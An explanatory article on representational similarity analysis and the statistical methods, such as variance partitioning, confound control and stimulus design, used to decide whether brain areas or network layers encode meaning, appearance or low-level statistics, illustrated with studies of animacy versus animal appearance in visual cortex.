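# Deciding whether meaning, perception or simple statistics explains a similarity structure: variance partitioning and confound control

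## Why several descriptions fit the same similarity structure

Variance partitioning and confound control are statistical methods for deciding which of several properties explains a pattern of similarities. Neuroscientists apply them to brain areas, and machine-learning researchers apply them to the layers of artificial neural networks. In both fields, researchers start with a system that responds to some things in nearly the same way and to others quite differently. For example, it may respond similarly to a dog and a cat but differently to a dog and a car. The system could be grouping things by meaning, but dogs and cats also look alike, and photographs of them may share simple statistics such as brightness or the amount of fine detail. A description based on brightness alone may therefore fit the same activity as well as one based on meaning.

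The central method in this work is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). A brain scanner records activity in voxels, which are small blocks of tissue, while a computer model of vision has artificial units, and nobody knows which voxel corresponds to which unit. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or a monkey's brain with a human's. RSA avoids this problem by comparing the similarities between activity patterns within one system with those within the other, instead of comparing the patterns directly.

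### From activity to a dissimilarity matrix

Take four pictures, of a dog, a cat, a car and a bicycle, and a system with only two units. Suppose the dog produces activity of 2 in one unit and 9 in the other, which we can write as (2, 9). The cat produces (3, 7), the car (9, 2) and the bicycle (6, 1). These activity patterns are points on a plane, and the straight-line distance between dog and cat is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. Doing the same for every pair gives a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per stimulus:

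| | dog | cat | car | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 2.2 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| **cat** | 2.2 | 0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| **car** | 9.9 | 7.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| **bicycle** | 8.9 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because a picture does not differ from itself, and the halves above and below it mirror each other, so six numbers contain all the information in the table. Papers often call the table an RDM, short for representational dissimilarity matrix. Its pattern of distances is the system's activation geometry.

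A real brain area has hundreds of voxels and an experiment may use 92 pictures, which makes 4,186 pairs, but the method is the same. Besides straight-line distance, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists the correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two activity patterns) and the Mahalanobis distance (the straight-line distance after a rescaling that evens out the noise).

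Swapping the two units or rotating the whole plane leaves all six distances unchanged. Schütt and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that the matrix abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. This lets a researcher compare a brain area with a network layer without matching their parts, but it also means that the matrix does not identify what the units respond to.

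To compare two systems, the researcher lists each system's distances in the same order and correlates the two lists. One list can come from a hypothesis instead of a recording. For example, if a brain area sorts things into animals and vehicles, dog and cat should be close, car and bicycle should be close, and each animal should be far from each vehicle. A matrix of these predicted distances is called a model matrix.

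### Three models of one geometry

Three hypotheses about the four pictures each give a set of distances between them. In the category model, the distance is 0 between two animals or two vehicles and 1 between an animal and a vehicle. The shape model uses invented ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much two outlines differ. The brightness model uses the difference in brightness between two photographs. The brightness values are 30 for the dog, 38 for the cat, 70 for the car and 62 for the bicycle, perhaps because the animals were on dark grass and the vehicles on a pale street.

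| Pair | Activity | Category | Shape | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2.2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| dog–car | 9.9 | 1 | 8 | 40 |
| dog–bicycle | 8.9 | 1 | 7 | 32 |
| cat–car | 7.8 | 1 | 7 | 32 |
| cat–bicycle | 6.7 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| car–bicycle | 3.2 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| *Pearson correlation with activity* | | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| *Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> with activity* | | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

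All three models fit the similarity structure. A researcher who had tested only the category model would have found a correlation of 0.93 and might well have reported that the system represents the difference between animals and vehicles, even though the brightness model has a higher correlation.

The ranking of the models also depends partly on the correlation measure. The category model ranks above the shape model with Pearson correlation, but below it with Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>. Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> compares every pair of cells in the matrix, scores +1 if activity and model put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders and 0 if either has a tie, and averages the scores. A category model has many ties, so it scores 0 on many pairs where a more detailed model predicts an order and could score −1. Nili and colleagues recommend τ<sub>A</sub> for this reason. They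 simulated brain data for 12 subjects from a geometry they had designed, so they knew which model was correct. That model ranked first with τ<sub>A</sub>, but two simplified category models scored significantly higher than it with Spearman's correlation, a common rank-based measure.

The three toy models all fit because their distance matrices are strongly correlated (0.93 for category and brightness, 0.89 for category and shape, 0.83 for shape and brightness). A property is a second-order confound when its pairwise distances correlate, over the stimuli in use, with those of the property of interest. "Second-order" means that the match is between distances, and the properties themselves need not resemble each other. If the four photographs were turned into negatives, the animals would be light and the vehicles dark, but every difference in brightness would stay the same. *Obstacles to inferring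 mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that registers only how surfaces reflect light and another that registers only overall shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both reflectance and shape, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both, so the two systems have nearly the same geometry over such a set of objects.

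When the confound is strong enough, the wrong model cannot help fitting. For any three lists A, B and C, the correlations obey

r(A,C) ≥ r(A,B) · r(B,C) − √[(1 − r(A,B)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)].

In the toy example, A is the activity, B is brightness and C is category. Because brightness fits the activity at 0.99 and correlates with category at 0.93, category must fit the activity at 0.85 or better, whatever the system is doing. Real data are noisier, and the correlations are usually too low to guarantee a positive fit, but one is still expected. Suppose a system tracks only brightness, the brightness model fits its noisy distances at 0.4, and brightness and category correlate at 0.5. The category model should then fit at about 0.2, even though category contributes nothing.

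Adding more pictures does not by itself separate the possible explanations. If every animal in a set of 92 pictures is darker than every vehicle, category and brightness are still confounded across the 4,186 pairwise distances.

### Why natural stimuli make this normal

Such coincidences are common outside invented examples, because members of a category tend to look alike. Dujmović and colleagues point to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs for training networks, in which dogs and cats are likely to resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an aeroplane or a ship. They also built networks that have similar geometry but rely on different features. Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) note in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* that scene categories have typical visual features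 too, such as the many vertical edges in forests and the horizon in beach scenes.

The best demonstration on real brains uses encoding models, which are regressions that predict the activity of each voxel directly from features of the stimulus. Because it does not use RSA, it shows that the problem does not come from distance matrices alone. In *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015) used data from four people who had looked at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes in a scanner. They built a model for each of three proposals from the literature about what three areas that respond strongly to scenes represent. The first model described each photograph by its Fourier power, meaning how much contrast it has at coarse and fine scales and at different orientations. The second used people's judgements of how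 far away the main content was. The third used labels for the objects in the picture, in 19 categories.

Each model predicted activity in the scene areas, but little of the explained variance was unique to any one model. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was "no good basis to favor any one" of the three hypotheses.

The same models also gave misleading results elsewhere in the brain. In V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, the object model showed raised responses to fruit and vegetables, to prepared food, and to a class of "creepy" animals that included insects and snakes. Lescroart and colleagues attribute this to differences in Fourier power between such pictures and the rest. In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the Fourier model showed a preference for fine detail at one oblique angle, which they attribute to the way people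 and animals tend to look in photographs. Because meaning and low-level statistics are correlated in such pictures, a model based on one can fit responses that are driven by the other. Many other experiments on V1 and the fusiform face area indicated which result to distrust, but earlier studies of the scene areas had supported all three kinds of description.

The same problem is easier to see in artificial networks. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared pairs of image-recognition networks using centred kernel alignment, which also compares two similarity matrices. A pretrained network and a fine-tuned one, working on similar kinds of images, scored 0.95, while two untrained networks with random weights scored 0.99. This is probably because images that are similar as raw input stay similar after a few layers of almost any processing, so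 both matrices inherit the structure of the dataset and a high score can reflect the images more than the networks.

### The noise ceiling

Correlations in real studies are usually far below those in the toy example. A low correlation may mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is noisy. The noise ceiling helps to distinguish these cases. It estimates the best fit any model could reach, given the noise and the differences between subjects. The true model's matrix is unknown, so Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the ceiling. For the upper bound, they average all subjects' matrices and correlate the average with each subject's own matrix. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes each subject's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's matrix with the average of the others. This somewhat underestimates the ceiling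 because the average is based on limited data. If the bounds are 0.35 and 0.42, a model that correlates at 0.38 has no detectable room for improvement, even though the correlation is low. For encoding models, researchers can instead estimate the ceiling by repeating stimuli. Lescroart and colleagues showed 126 of their photographs twelve times each and estimated how much of a voxel's response was consistent across repetitions.

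The ceiling measures how completely a model fits, but a wrong model can also fit completely. When Nili and colleagues used Spearman's correlation in their simulation, the true model reached the ceiling range, but so did the two category models that scored higher than it.

### Which description deserves the credit

A content attribution is the claim that a system's internal states represent one particular kind of property, such as the category of an object. A raw correlation between a geometry and a model matrix shows that the system's activity carries information that lines up with the model over these stimuli. Nili and colleagues call this "a very low bar", and in their simulation every candidate matrix but one was significantly related to the data, several with very small correlations. A raw correlation therefore cannot settle a content attribution, and Nili and colleagues advise testing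 many models against each other.

That advice is sound, but it only protects against rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experimenter who looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that is red when ripe and green when not. If the analysis leaves out colour, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. If the experimenter includes colour and uses apples that can be ripe and green, the mistake becomes visible, because among apples of one colour the response carries no information about ripeness.

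The question is which of several rival descriptions explains a given activation geometry, and how well we can determine this with the available methods.

Ecologists faced a version of this problem before neuroscientists did. The mix of species at a site depends on both the local environment and the site's location, and neighbouring sites tend to have similar environments. *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation* (Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau, 1992) splits the variation in species abundance into a part explained only by the environment, a part explained only by location, a part shared by the two, and a part that neither explains. The paper applies the method to mites in a peat blanket, forest vegetation and aquatic bacteria. The method uses ordinary regression and can also be applied to distances between activity patterns. In the four-item example, category and brightness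 together explain 98 per cent of the variance in the distances, and 87 of those 98 points are shared between them.

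## Writing the rival descriptions as model matrices

Before dividing variance between category and brightness, a researcher has to express each as a matrix. This was easy for four pictures. In a real study, the researcher has to decide how to measure meaning, appearance and simple statistics, and how to turn each measurement into distances. These decisions affect the result, since even a correct hypothesis can explain little variance if its matrix represents it badly.

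### The candidates

Most model matrices come from a fairly short list of sources:

| Structure | What the researcher measures | Distance between two stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Category labels | 0 if the labels match, 1 if they differ |
| Semantic | Feature norms (properties that people list for each concept) | One minus the cosine between the lists |
| Semantic | Text embeddings (vectors that a language model computes for a word or description) | One minus the cosine between the vectors |
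| Perceptual | Ratings of shape or overall appearance | The similarity rating, reversed |
| Perceptual | Activity in a layer of a vision network | Cosine or correlation distance |
| Low-level | Pixel values or spatial frequency | Straight-line distance |
| Low-level | Word length or log word frequency | Absolute difference |
| Low-level | Position in a sequence | Number of places apart |
| Low-level | Tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input) | One minus the share of tokens in common |

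The cosine measures the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Martin, Douglas and colleagues (2018), in *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features*, built a perceptual and a semantic matrix for the same 40 objects. They asked 1,185 people to rate how alike pairs of named objects look, and 1,600 others to each list conceptual features of one object, such as "used to style hair" for a hairdryer. A hairdryer looks rather like a gun but shared no listed features with it, whereas it shared several with a comb.

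Text embeddings take almost no human work, unlike feature norms, but they are less purely semantic. Martin and colleagues also tried word2vec, a model that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in news text. Its matrix correlated with the feature norms but also with the ratings of appearance, which is not surprising, since people often write about what things look like. For hairdryer and gun, which look alike, word2vec gave a similarity of 0.16, while the feature norms gave 0.

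The problem grows when the text describes a picture. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) took 906 photographs with six sets of captions, one written by people and five by AI models, and embedded every caption with five language models trained only on text. A paper could call any of the resulting matrices a "semantic model", but their fit to brain activity depended on the captions. Replacing the human captions with the longest AI-written ones raised one language model's estimated fit to face-selective areas from 0.12 to 0.17. In place-selective areas, most of the AI-written captions fitted worse than the human ones.

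Caption length also correlated with the amount of visual wording, at 0.77 to 0.88. Part of this correlation arises because Bavaresco and colleagues summed a visual rating over every word, so each extra word raises the total. But the longer captions also had about twice the proportion of adjectives as the shorter ones. A caption about a black locomotive with a yellow front, for example, describes appearance as much as meaning.

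### Labels, dimensions and weights

Category labels are the easiest semantic model to interpret, but often the weakest. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, used encoding models to compare 52 all-or-none categories with 30 graded dimensions derived from people's similarity judgements. The brain scans came from three people who had each seen 8,740 pictures. In higher visual areas, the median unique variance was 2 per cent for the categories and 10 per cent for the dimensions, with 19 per cent shared. The label "animal" gives every animal the same value, while the dimensions had a separate value for each picture. The dimensions describe both meaning and appearance, including "animal-related" as well as "red" and "round", so their advantage is not evidence against a semantic explanation.

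How general the labels are also matters. Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, asked volunteers to label 92 pictures and compared the labels with magnetic recordings of brain activity. In higher visual areas, basic categories such as "dog" and subordinate ones such as "great dane" explained variance, but the five broadest labels did not, so a study using only those five would have found no sign of category there.

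Jozwik and colleagues did not put all their labels into one fixed matrix. They made a separate matrix for each of 229 labels, with 0 for two pictures that both had or both lacked the label and 1 for the rest, and let a regression choose the weights:

d(i,j) = w₁d₁(i,j) + w₂d₂(i,j) + … + w₂₂₉d₂₂₉(i,j).

Equal weights would imply that "brown" matters as much to the brain as "face". But a regression with 229 weights can fit noise, so they estimated the weights on 84 pictures and predicted the distances among the other eight, repeating this until every pair had a prediction. They did the same for 26 matrices from network layers, so that both models benefited from fitting.

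A single fixed matrix is useful because it commits the researcher to a definite hypothesis. A weighted model gives the hypothesis a better chance of fitting the data, but its content can change from one brain area to the next. Running both is a sensible check. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) compares networks with the brain using weights fitted on separate images, then again using only each network's best-fitting layer, and the results are qualitatively similar.

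Another problem is that similar matrices, when entered separately, reduce each other's unique variance. Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, used 18 networks that had the same architecture and training images but different tasks. In one area, two networks trained on semantic tasks each explained less unique variance than a network trained on a three-dimensional task. Dwivedi and colleagues did not conclude that the three-dimensional network explained the area better, because variance shared by the two semantic networks counts as unique to neither. For their main comparison, they averaged the matrices within the two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic groups.

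### The distance measure

Three common measures can disagree even about very simple patterns. Here are two pairs of patterns over three units:

| Pair | Straight-line | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) | 1.7 | 0.007 | 0 |

Euclidean distance reflects differences in the overall strength of a response. Cosine distance does not change when the whole pattern doubles, and correlation distance also does not change when a constant is added to every unit. The choice of distance therefore depends on whether response strength is part of the hypothesis.

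The choice of distance measure can also depend on how the data were processed. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) uses correlation distance for brain recordings but cosine distance for network layers. It first ran the layers through principal component analysis, which reduces the number of dimensions and may rotate the axes. Rotation leaves cosines unchanged, but it changes the average across axes that correlation distance subtracts.

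Researchers often compare the finished matrices by rank, which *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes avoids assuming a linear relation between the two scales of distance. Squaring every distance, for example, would not change the result, but switching from straight-line to cosine distance could, because it may change which pairs are closest. The paper argues more broadly that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it.

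### Why a network layer is a poor measure of appearance

Many researchers use the layers of a vision network as their perceptual model. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, for instance, uses successive layers as a proxy for visual features of low to high complexity. This is convenient because a network can process any picture. But most of these networks learned by sorting photographs into categories, so their later layers contain category information too.

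In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) measured this mixture in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. They used the activity of its second-to-last layer to pick the odd one out in 20 million sets of three pictures, then found 70 dimensions that reproduced those choices. Raters judged many of these dimensions to be visual, such as "round" or "green", others to be semantic, such as "food-related", and some to be both.

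If a researcher enters such a layer as the perceptual rival of a category matrix, the layer may already contain the category information, so the category matrix can explain no additional variance. The reverse result is also hard to interpret. Groen and colleagues used the seventh of eight layers as their visual model of scenes. When they tested the other layers, the third fitted one scene area about as well as the seventh and eighth did, and in another area the third layer of a scene-trained network fitted best. Finding that network features explain these areas therefore doesn't show whether the features are textures or objects. Ratings of appearance are slower to collect but easier to interpret.

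### Nuisance matrices

A nuisance matrix describes something that could produce similarity but is not of interest. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, included three nuisance matrices. They scanned 102 adults on the first of seven days of learning an artificial language with 13 words. The participants heard 288 phrases and sentences, judged whether each was grammatical, and received feedback. The researchers also trained small language models on the same language, one to predict the next token, one to classify sentences as grammatical or not, and one to do both. They computed a matrix of cosine distances for each layer of each model and used these matrices in a regression to predict the distances between brain patterns.

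The first nuisance matrix came from an untrained copy of the network, to account for similarity that comes from the architecture and input alone. The second recorded differences in sentence length, because longer sentences take more processing. The third recorded which experimental block each item belonged to.

The block matrix was necessary because the blocks ran in a fixed order, with two blocks of noun phrases, then two of short subject–verb phrases, then two of full sentences. Items of the same type were therefore close together in time, and they were also similar in length. With 48 items per block, a matrix that gives 0 to pairs from the same block and 1 to all others correlates at 0.63 with a matrix of grammatical type. Controlling for block guards against mistaking an effect of time for an effect of grammar, but it can also remove a real response to grammar. With the controls, the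 model trained on prediction matched brain activity better than the other two in 8 of 12 brain networks.

An untrained network can be a much stronger rival in some comparisons than in others. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained versions of 79 architectures predicted human similarity judgements with an accuracy of 0.352, barely above chance (0.333), while trained models reached 0.438. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained image network fitted human V1 better than a trained one, by 0.03 to 0.04. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) reports that this ranking depends on how the researcher normalises the features.

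Shuffling the stimuli shows what fit to expect by chance, but a trained network could beat that level through its architecture alone. Comparing it with an untrained copy controls for architecture. *Reason to Play* (2026) tests how well language models and their untrained copies predict the brain activity of people playing video games. The trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as the untrained copies, so architecture explains little of their success.

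### Similarity from task timing

The timing of a task can create similarity structure even when the brain contributes nothing. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, analysed scans from a decision task with 16 conditions, some of which often followed certain others. Activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex formed three groups that matched the structure of the task, but white noise put through the same analysis produced nearly the same matrix. The noise explained 84 ± 12 per cent of the variance in the real distances, so the grouping alone is not good evidence that the area represents the task's structure.

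The cause is the slowness of the signal. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, and the response to one event usually lasts more than 12 seconds, so responses to neighbouring events overlap. A regression has to divide the overlapping signal between them, and if it gives too much to one it gives too little to the other. For two conditions whose expected time courses correlate at 0.5, white noise alone produces patterns that correlate at −0.5. In general, the covariance of the estimated patterns is

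U + σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹,

where U is the true covariance, σ² is the variance of the noise, and X holds the expected time course of each condition. The second term depends only on the timing of the task and the amount of noise.

Using the raw signal instead of the regression does not solve the problem, because noise in these scans changes slowly and events close in time share it. When Cai and colleagues paired scans of resting people with invented event times, similarity structure still appeared. Randomising the order of conditions helps. So does comparing patterns from separate scanning runs, although noise then makes the similarities look too small. Cai and colleagues' method estimates U directly from the scans, which reduces the bias but does not remove it when the data are very noisy. A researcher can also run white noise through the study's design and use the result as a nuisance matrix. A block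 matrix accounts for only part of the problem because it gives all pairs within a block the same value, whether they are seconds or minutes apart.

### Correlating the models with one another

Before looking at any brain or network data, the researcher should correlate all the model matrices with one another and report the table. For Martin and colleagues' 40 objects, the values of Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> are:

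| | Feature norms | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings of appearance** | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| **Feature norms** | | 0.11 |

The 0.01 is helpful because it means that appearance and meaning are nearly unrelated over these objects. The 0.11 is low for two matrices that are both supposed to measure meaning. Ties probably lower it, since many pairs of objects share no listed features, but a study could still reach different conclusions depending on which matrix it used.

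Groen and colleagues selected their scenes to keep the correlations between their three models low, and report Pearson correlations of 0.23 to 0.26. In Yang and colleagues' study, the matrices of the prediction and feedback models correlated at only 0.08, but in the second layer the combined model correlated with the feedback model at 0.54, which makes those two harder to separate. The table should also include the nuisance matrices.

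Low correlations between pairs of model matrices are not quite enough to separate their contributions, because several matrices can together predict another. For example, three uncorrelated matrices that each correlate at 0.5 with a fourth together explain 75 per cent of its variance. Regressing each matrix on all the others is therefore a useful check. If the others predict a matrix almost completely, no analysis of the data can show what that matrix adds, and the researcher needs different stimuli or a different way of writing the hypothesis as a matrix.

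## Choosing stimuli on which the rivals disagree

When two model matrices correlate strongly, the most direct remedy is to change the stimuli before collecting data. A category model and an appearance model make the same prediction about a dog and a cat, but opposite predictions about a snake and a coil of rope, which look alike but belong to different categories. Researchers can get more pairs like this by crossing two properties, using objects that look like something else, selecting items based on ratings, or computing new stimuli from the models.

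### Crossing two properties

In a crossed design, every value of one property occurs with every value of the other. Four sentences are enough to cross wording with meaning:

| | The dog is the pursuer | The cat is the pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| **First wording** | The dog chased the cat | The cat chased the dog |
| **Second wording** | A hound ran after a kitty | A kitty ran after a hound |

The two sentences in each row have the same words but different meanings, so a system that registers only which words are present should respond similarly to both. The two in each column have nearly the same meaning but no words in common, so a system that tracks who chased whom should respond similarly to both.

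Crossing the properties still leaves their distances negatively correlated. Of the six pairs of sentences, two share their wording, two share their meaning and none shares both, so the wording and meaning distance matrices correlate at −0.5. With n sentences in each of the four cells, the correlation is −1/(2(2n − 1)), which is only about −0.03 for ten sentences per cell.

Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations*, crossed shape with category in 54 greyscale pictures. Each of six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles and tools) had one picture in each of nine shapes. Sixteen people arranged the pictures by shape and by meaning, and the two resulting matrices correlated at −0.01.

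The researchers then compared both matrices with scans of 14 other people. Early visual cortex and the scene areas matched only shape, three parietal and frontal areas matched only category, and seven areas matched both, including those that respond strongly to objects, faces and bodies. Category information increased relative to shape information from the back of the brain to the front. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar shift along the visual pathway, although the analysis of one of its stimulus sets still relied on partial correlations.

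Even in a crossed design, the researcher has to decide what counts as shape. Bracci and Op de Beeck also compared the pictures' silhouettes pixel by pixel, and the resulting matrix correlated at only 0.25 with the one from people's judgements of shape. Brain areas further back matched the silhouettes better, while those further forward matched perceived shape better. A design that makes category independent of one measure of shape may therefore leave category correlated with another.

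Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen (2016), in *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, used animals and inanimate objects matched in shape, such as a snake and a rope. Their 16 objects formed four groups of similar shape, each with two animals and two inanimate objects. To measure visual similarity, they asked people to find one picture among 15 copies of another. People take longer to find a picture that looks like the ones around it, so they used one divided by the search time as the distance between the two pictures. Within the shape groups, an animal and an inanimate object were on average as hard to tell apart as two members of the same category.

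In scans of 17 people, category still predicted part of the geometry in the fusiform gyrus and in lateral visual cortex after the analysis accounted for visual similarity. Areas that respond more strongly to animals or to inanimate objects also did so for six of the eight matched pairs. They showed no difference between a snail and a bun, and Proklova and colleagues speculate that this is because people often see empty snail shells.

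These designs depend on unusual items, because a researcher who needs an elongated or round member of every category has to pass over many typical ones. Bracci and Op de Beeck also left out human faces and bodies, which produce some of the strongest responses in animal-preferring areas.

Leaving out such items can weaken the fit of a correct model, because it narrows the range of the property. If a model's fit is r = 0.5 over a wide range of stimuli, halving the spread of its distances while the noise stays the same lowers the expected fit to r = 0.28. A weak category effect in a tightly matched set is therefore poor evidence that category matters little in ordinary vision.

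Matching also keeps sets small. Proklova and colleagues had several photographs of each object but analysed 16 objects, which make only 120 pairs.

### Objects that look like animals

In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used pictures that separate what a thing looks like from what it is. They collected nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a version of the object that looked like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. They compared two models, one based on whether the picture shows a living animal and the other on whether it shows something that looks like an animal.

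| Pair | Number of pairs | Animacy model | Appearance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and look-alike | 81 | Different | Alike |
| Look-alike and ordinary object | 81 | Alike | Different |
| Animal and ordinary object | 81 | Different | Different |
| Two of the same kind | 108 | Alike | Alike |

The models disagree on 162 of the 351 pairs, and their matrices correlate at only 0.07.

When people arranged the pictures by general similarity, their judgements correlated at 0.66 with the animacy model and 0.41 with the appearance model. The final layers of two image classifiers, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, correlated at 0.73 and 0.55 with the animacy model and at about zero with the appearance model. So both the people and the networks grouped the cow-shaped mug mainly with other objects.

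The opposite was true in the ventral visual cortex, which supports object recognition. In scans of 16 people, the appearance model fitted both the front and the back of this region better than the animacy model did. This was true even when people had to judge whether the picture showed a living animal, and so answer "no" to the look-alikes. In the front part, the activity for a cow-shaped mug was also more similar to the activity for a cow than to the activity for other animals, but it was not significantly more similar to the activity for a plain mug than to the activity for other objects.

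Later work suggests that the mismatch with the brain is not peculiar to old networks such as VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) produced the bias towards animals by training networks explicitly on animal-shaped objects. None of the alternatives they tried produced it, including training on the broad distinction between animate and inanimate things, sensitivity to faces and bodies, a preference for shape over texture, recurrent connections and visual processing informed by language. This does not establish that people acquire the bias in the same way as the networks.

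One disadvantage of the design is that look-alikes are odd objects. People took longer to answer questions about them in both tasks, and the ventral visual cortex responded more strongly to them than to animals or ordinary objects. Bracci and colleagues attribute the stronger response to task difficulty. The sample of animals and objects is also small, at nine sets of three.

The design also lacks animals that look like objects, such as stick insects. Every animal looks like an animal, so across individual pictures, being an animal and looking like one still correlate at 0.5, even though their distances barely correlate. A geometry that puts animals far from ordinary objects, with look-alikes halfway between, would fit both models. To check what the animacy fit meant, Bracci and colleagues tested directly whether activity separated animals from look-alikes. It did in the front part of the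 ventral visual cortex, though less than it separated either from ordinary objects. In the back part, the separation was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Does visual cortex represent animacy or appearance?

The 2016 and 2019 results seem to conflict. In the 2016 studies, category explained part of the geometry that shape could not, which suggests that the ventral visual cortex represents what a thing is. The 2019 study suggests that the same region represents how a thing looks, because it grouped objects with the animals they resembled.

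One argument for the first reading comes from people blind from birth. Proklova and colleagues cite studies in which spoken words for animals and for large objects activated the region in blind people in much the same arrangement as in sighted people, so the arrangement does not require visual experience. However, the region also processes shapes learned through touch or sound, so it may still reflect shape in blind people.

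The second reading can also explain the 2016 results. The researchers had matched or crossed shape, but their animals still looked like animals. A snake may have the same outline as a rope, for example, but it also has eyes. If an area responds to eyes, its activity will separate snakes from ropes, and the analysis will count this as an effect of category. Proklova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely that any visual feature varied consistently with category without affecting the search times.

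Recordings from monkeys also favour a visual explanation. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* (2013) found that most clusters of similar responses contained both animate and inanimate objects. A trained classifier could still separate the two classes after the researchers minimised visual similarity within each class. The paper attributes this success to compact subgroups, such as faces and four-limbed animals, rather than to a general representation of animacy.

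Evidence about timing suggests that both kinds of information may be present. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at similar pictures. The first responses to look-alikes were very similar to those for animals. Activity that reflected their true identity as objects came later and was weaker. In *Disentangling the representations of object shape and object category in the brain*, Proklova (2017) found no category information in magnetic recordings after removing visual similarity. The category signal in the earlier scans may therefore have been visual, but Proklova's interpretation is that magnetic recordings are less sensitive to category information that is independent of shape.

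Appearance therefore seems to influence the ventral visual cortex more strongly than animacy, which makes a smaller contribution towards the front. The 2016 studies are good evidence against outline alone as the explanation, but they cannot show that animacy matters more than looking like an animal, because the two properties were correlated in their stimuli.

Even with the look-alikes, we cannot tell whether the representation is visual or conceptual. Neither a photograph of a cow nor a cow-shaped mug is alive, but both may bring the idea of a cow to mind, which could make their activity patterns similar. The early response that Chen and colleagues found makes slow reasoning an unlikely cause, but people can recognise an animal very quickly, so recognition could still explain the similarity.

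### Properties left out of the design

The problem with the snake's eyes is a general one. Removing the correlation between two properties does nothing to stop a third from correlating with either or both. If the distances for properties A and B are uncorrelated, the only limit on a third property C is

r(A,C)² + r(B,C)² ≤ 1.

C can therefore correlate at 0.7 with both A and B. If a brain area tracks only C, the models for A and B will each correlate at 0.7 with its geometry, and the researcher may report that the area uses A and B independently.

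The four sentences about the dog and the cat have the same weakness. When the dog is the pursuer, the first noun is always a word for a dog, so a system that registers only whether the first noun means "dog" or "cat" would have exactly the geometry that the meaning model predicts, without representing who chased whom. Adding "The cat was chased by the dog" would help, because it describes the same event as the first sentence but starts with a different noun. The first wording also always has five words and the second six, so a system that only counts words would match the wording model perfectly.

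Animacy includes several properties. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* (2022) lists being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency (the ability to act towards goals) and being unpredictable. Most animals have all five properties and most household objects have none, so researchers who only separate being alive from looking like an animal can still mistake an effect of agency or movement for an effect of one of those two.

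*The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex* (2019) describes a related problem. Activity in this region changes gradually from objects and insects to birds and mammals, which some researchers take as evidence that the region represents agency, but mammals also look more like people than insects do. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* (2021) separates an animal's biological classification from its resemblance to human faces and bodies, and attributes the apparent scale of animacy to the resemblance. *Representational dynamics of the main dimensions of object space* (2025) reports that selectivity for faces and bodies follows the timing of biological classification but not of animacy.

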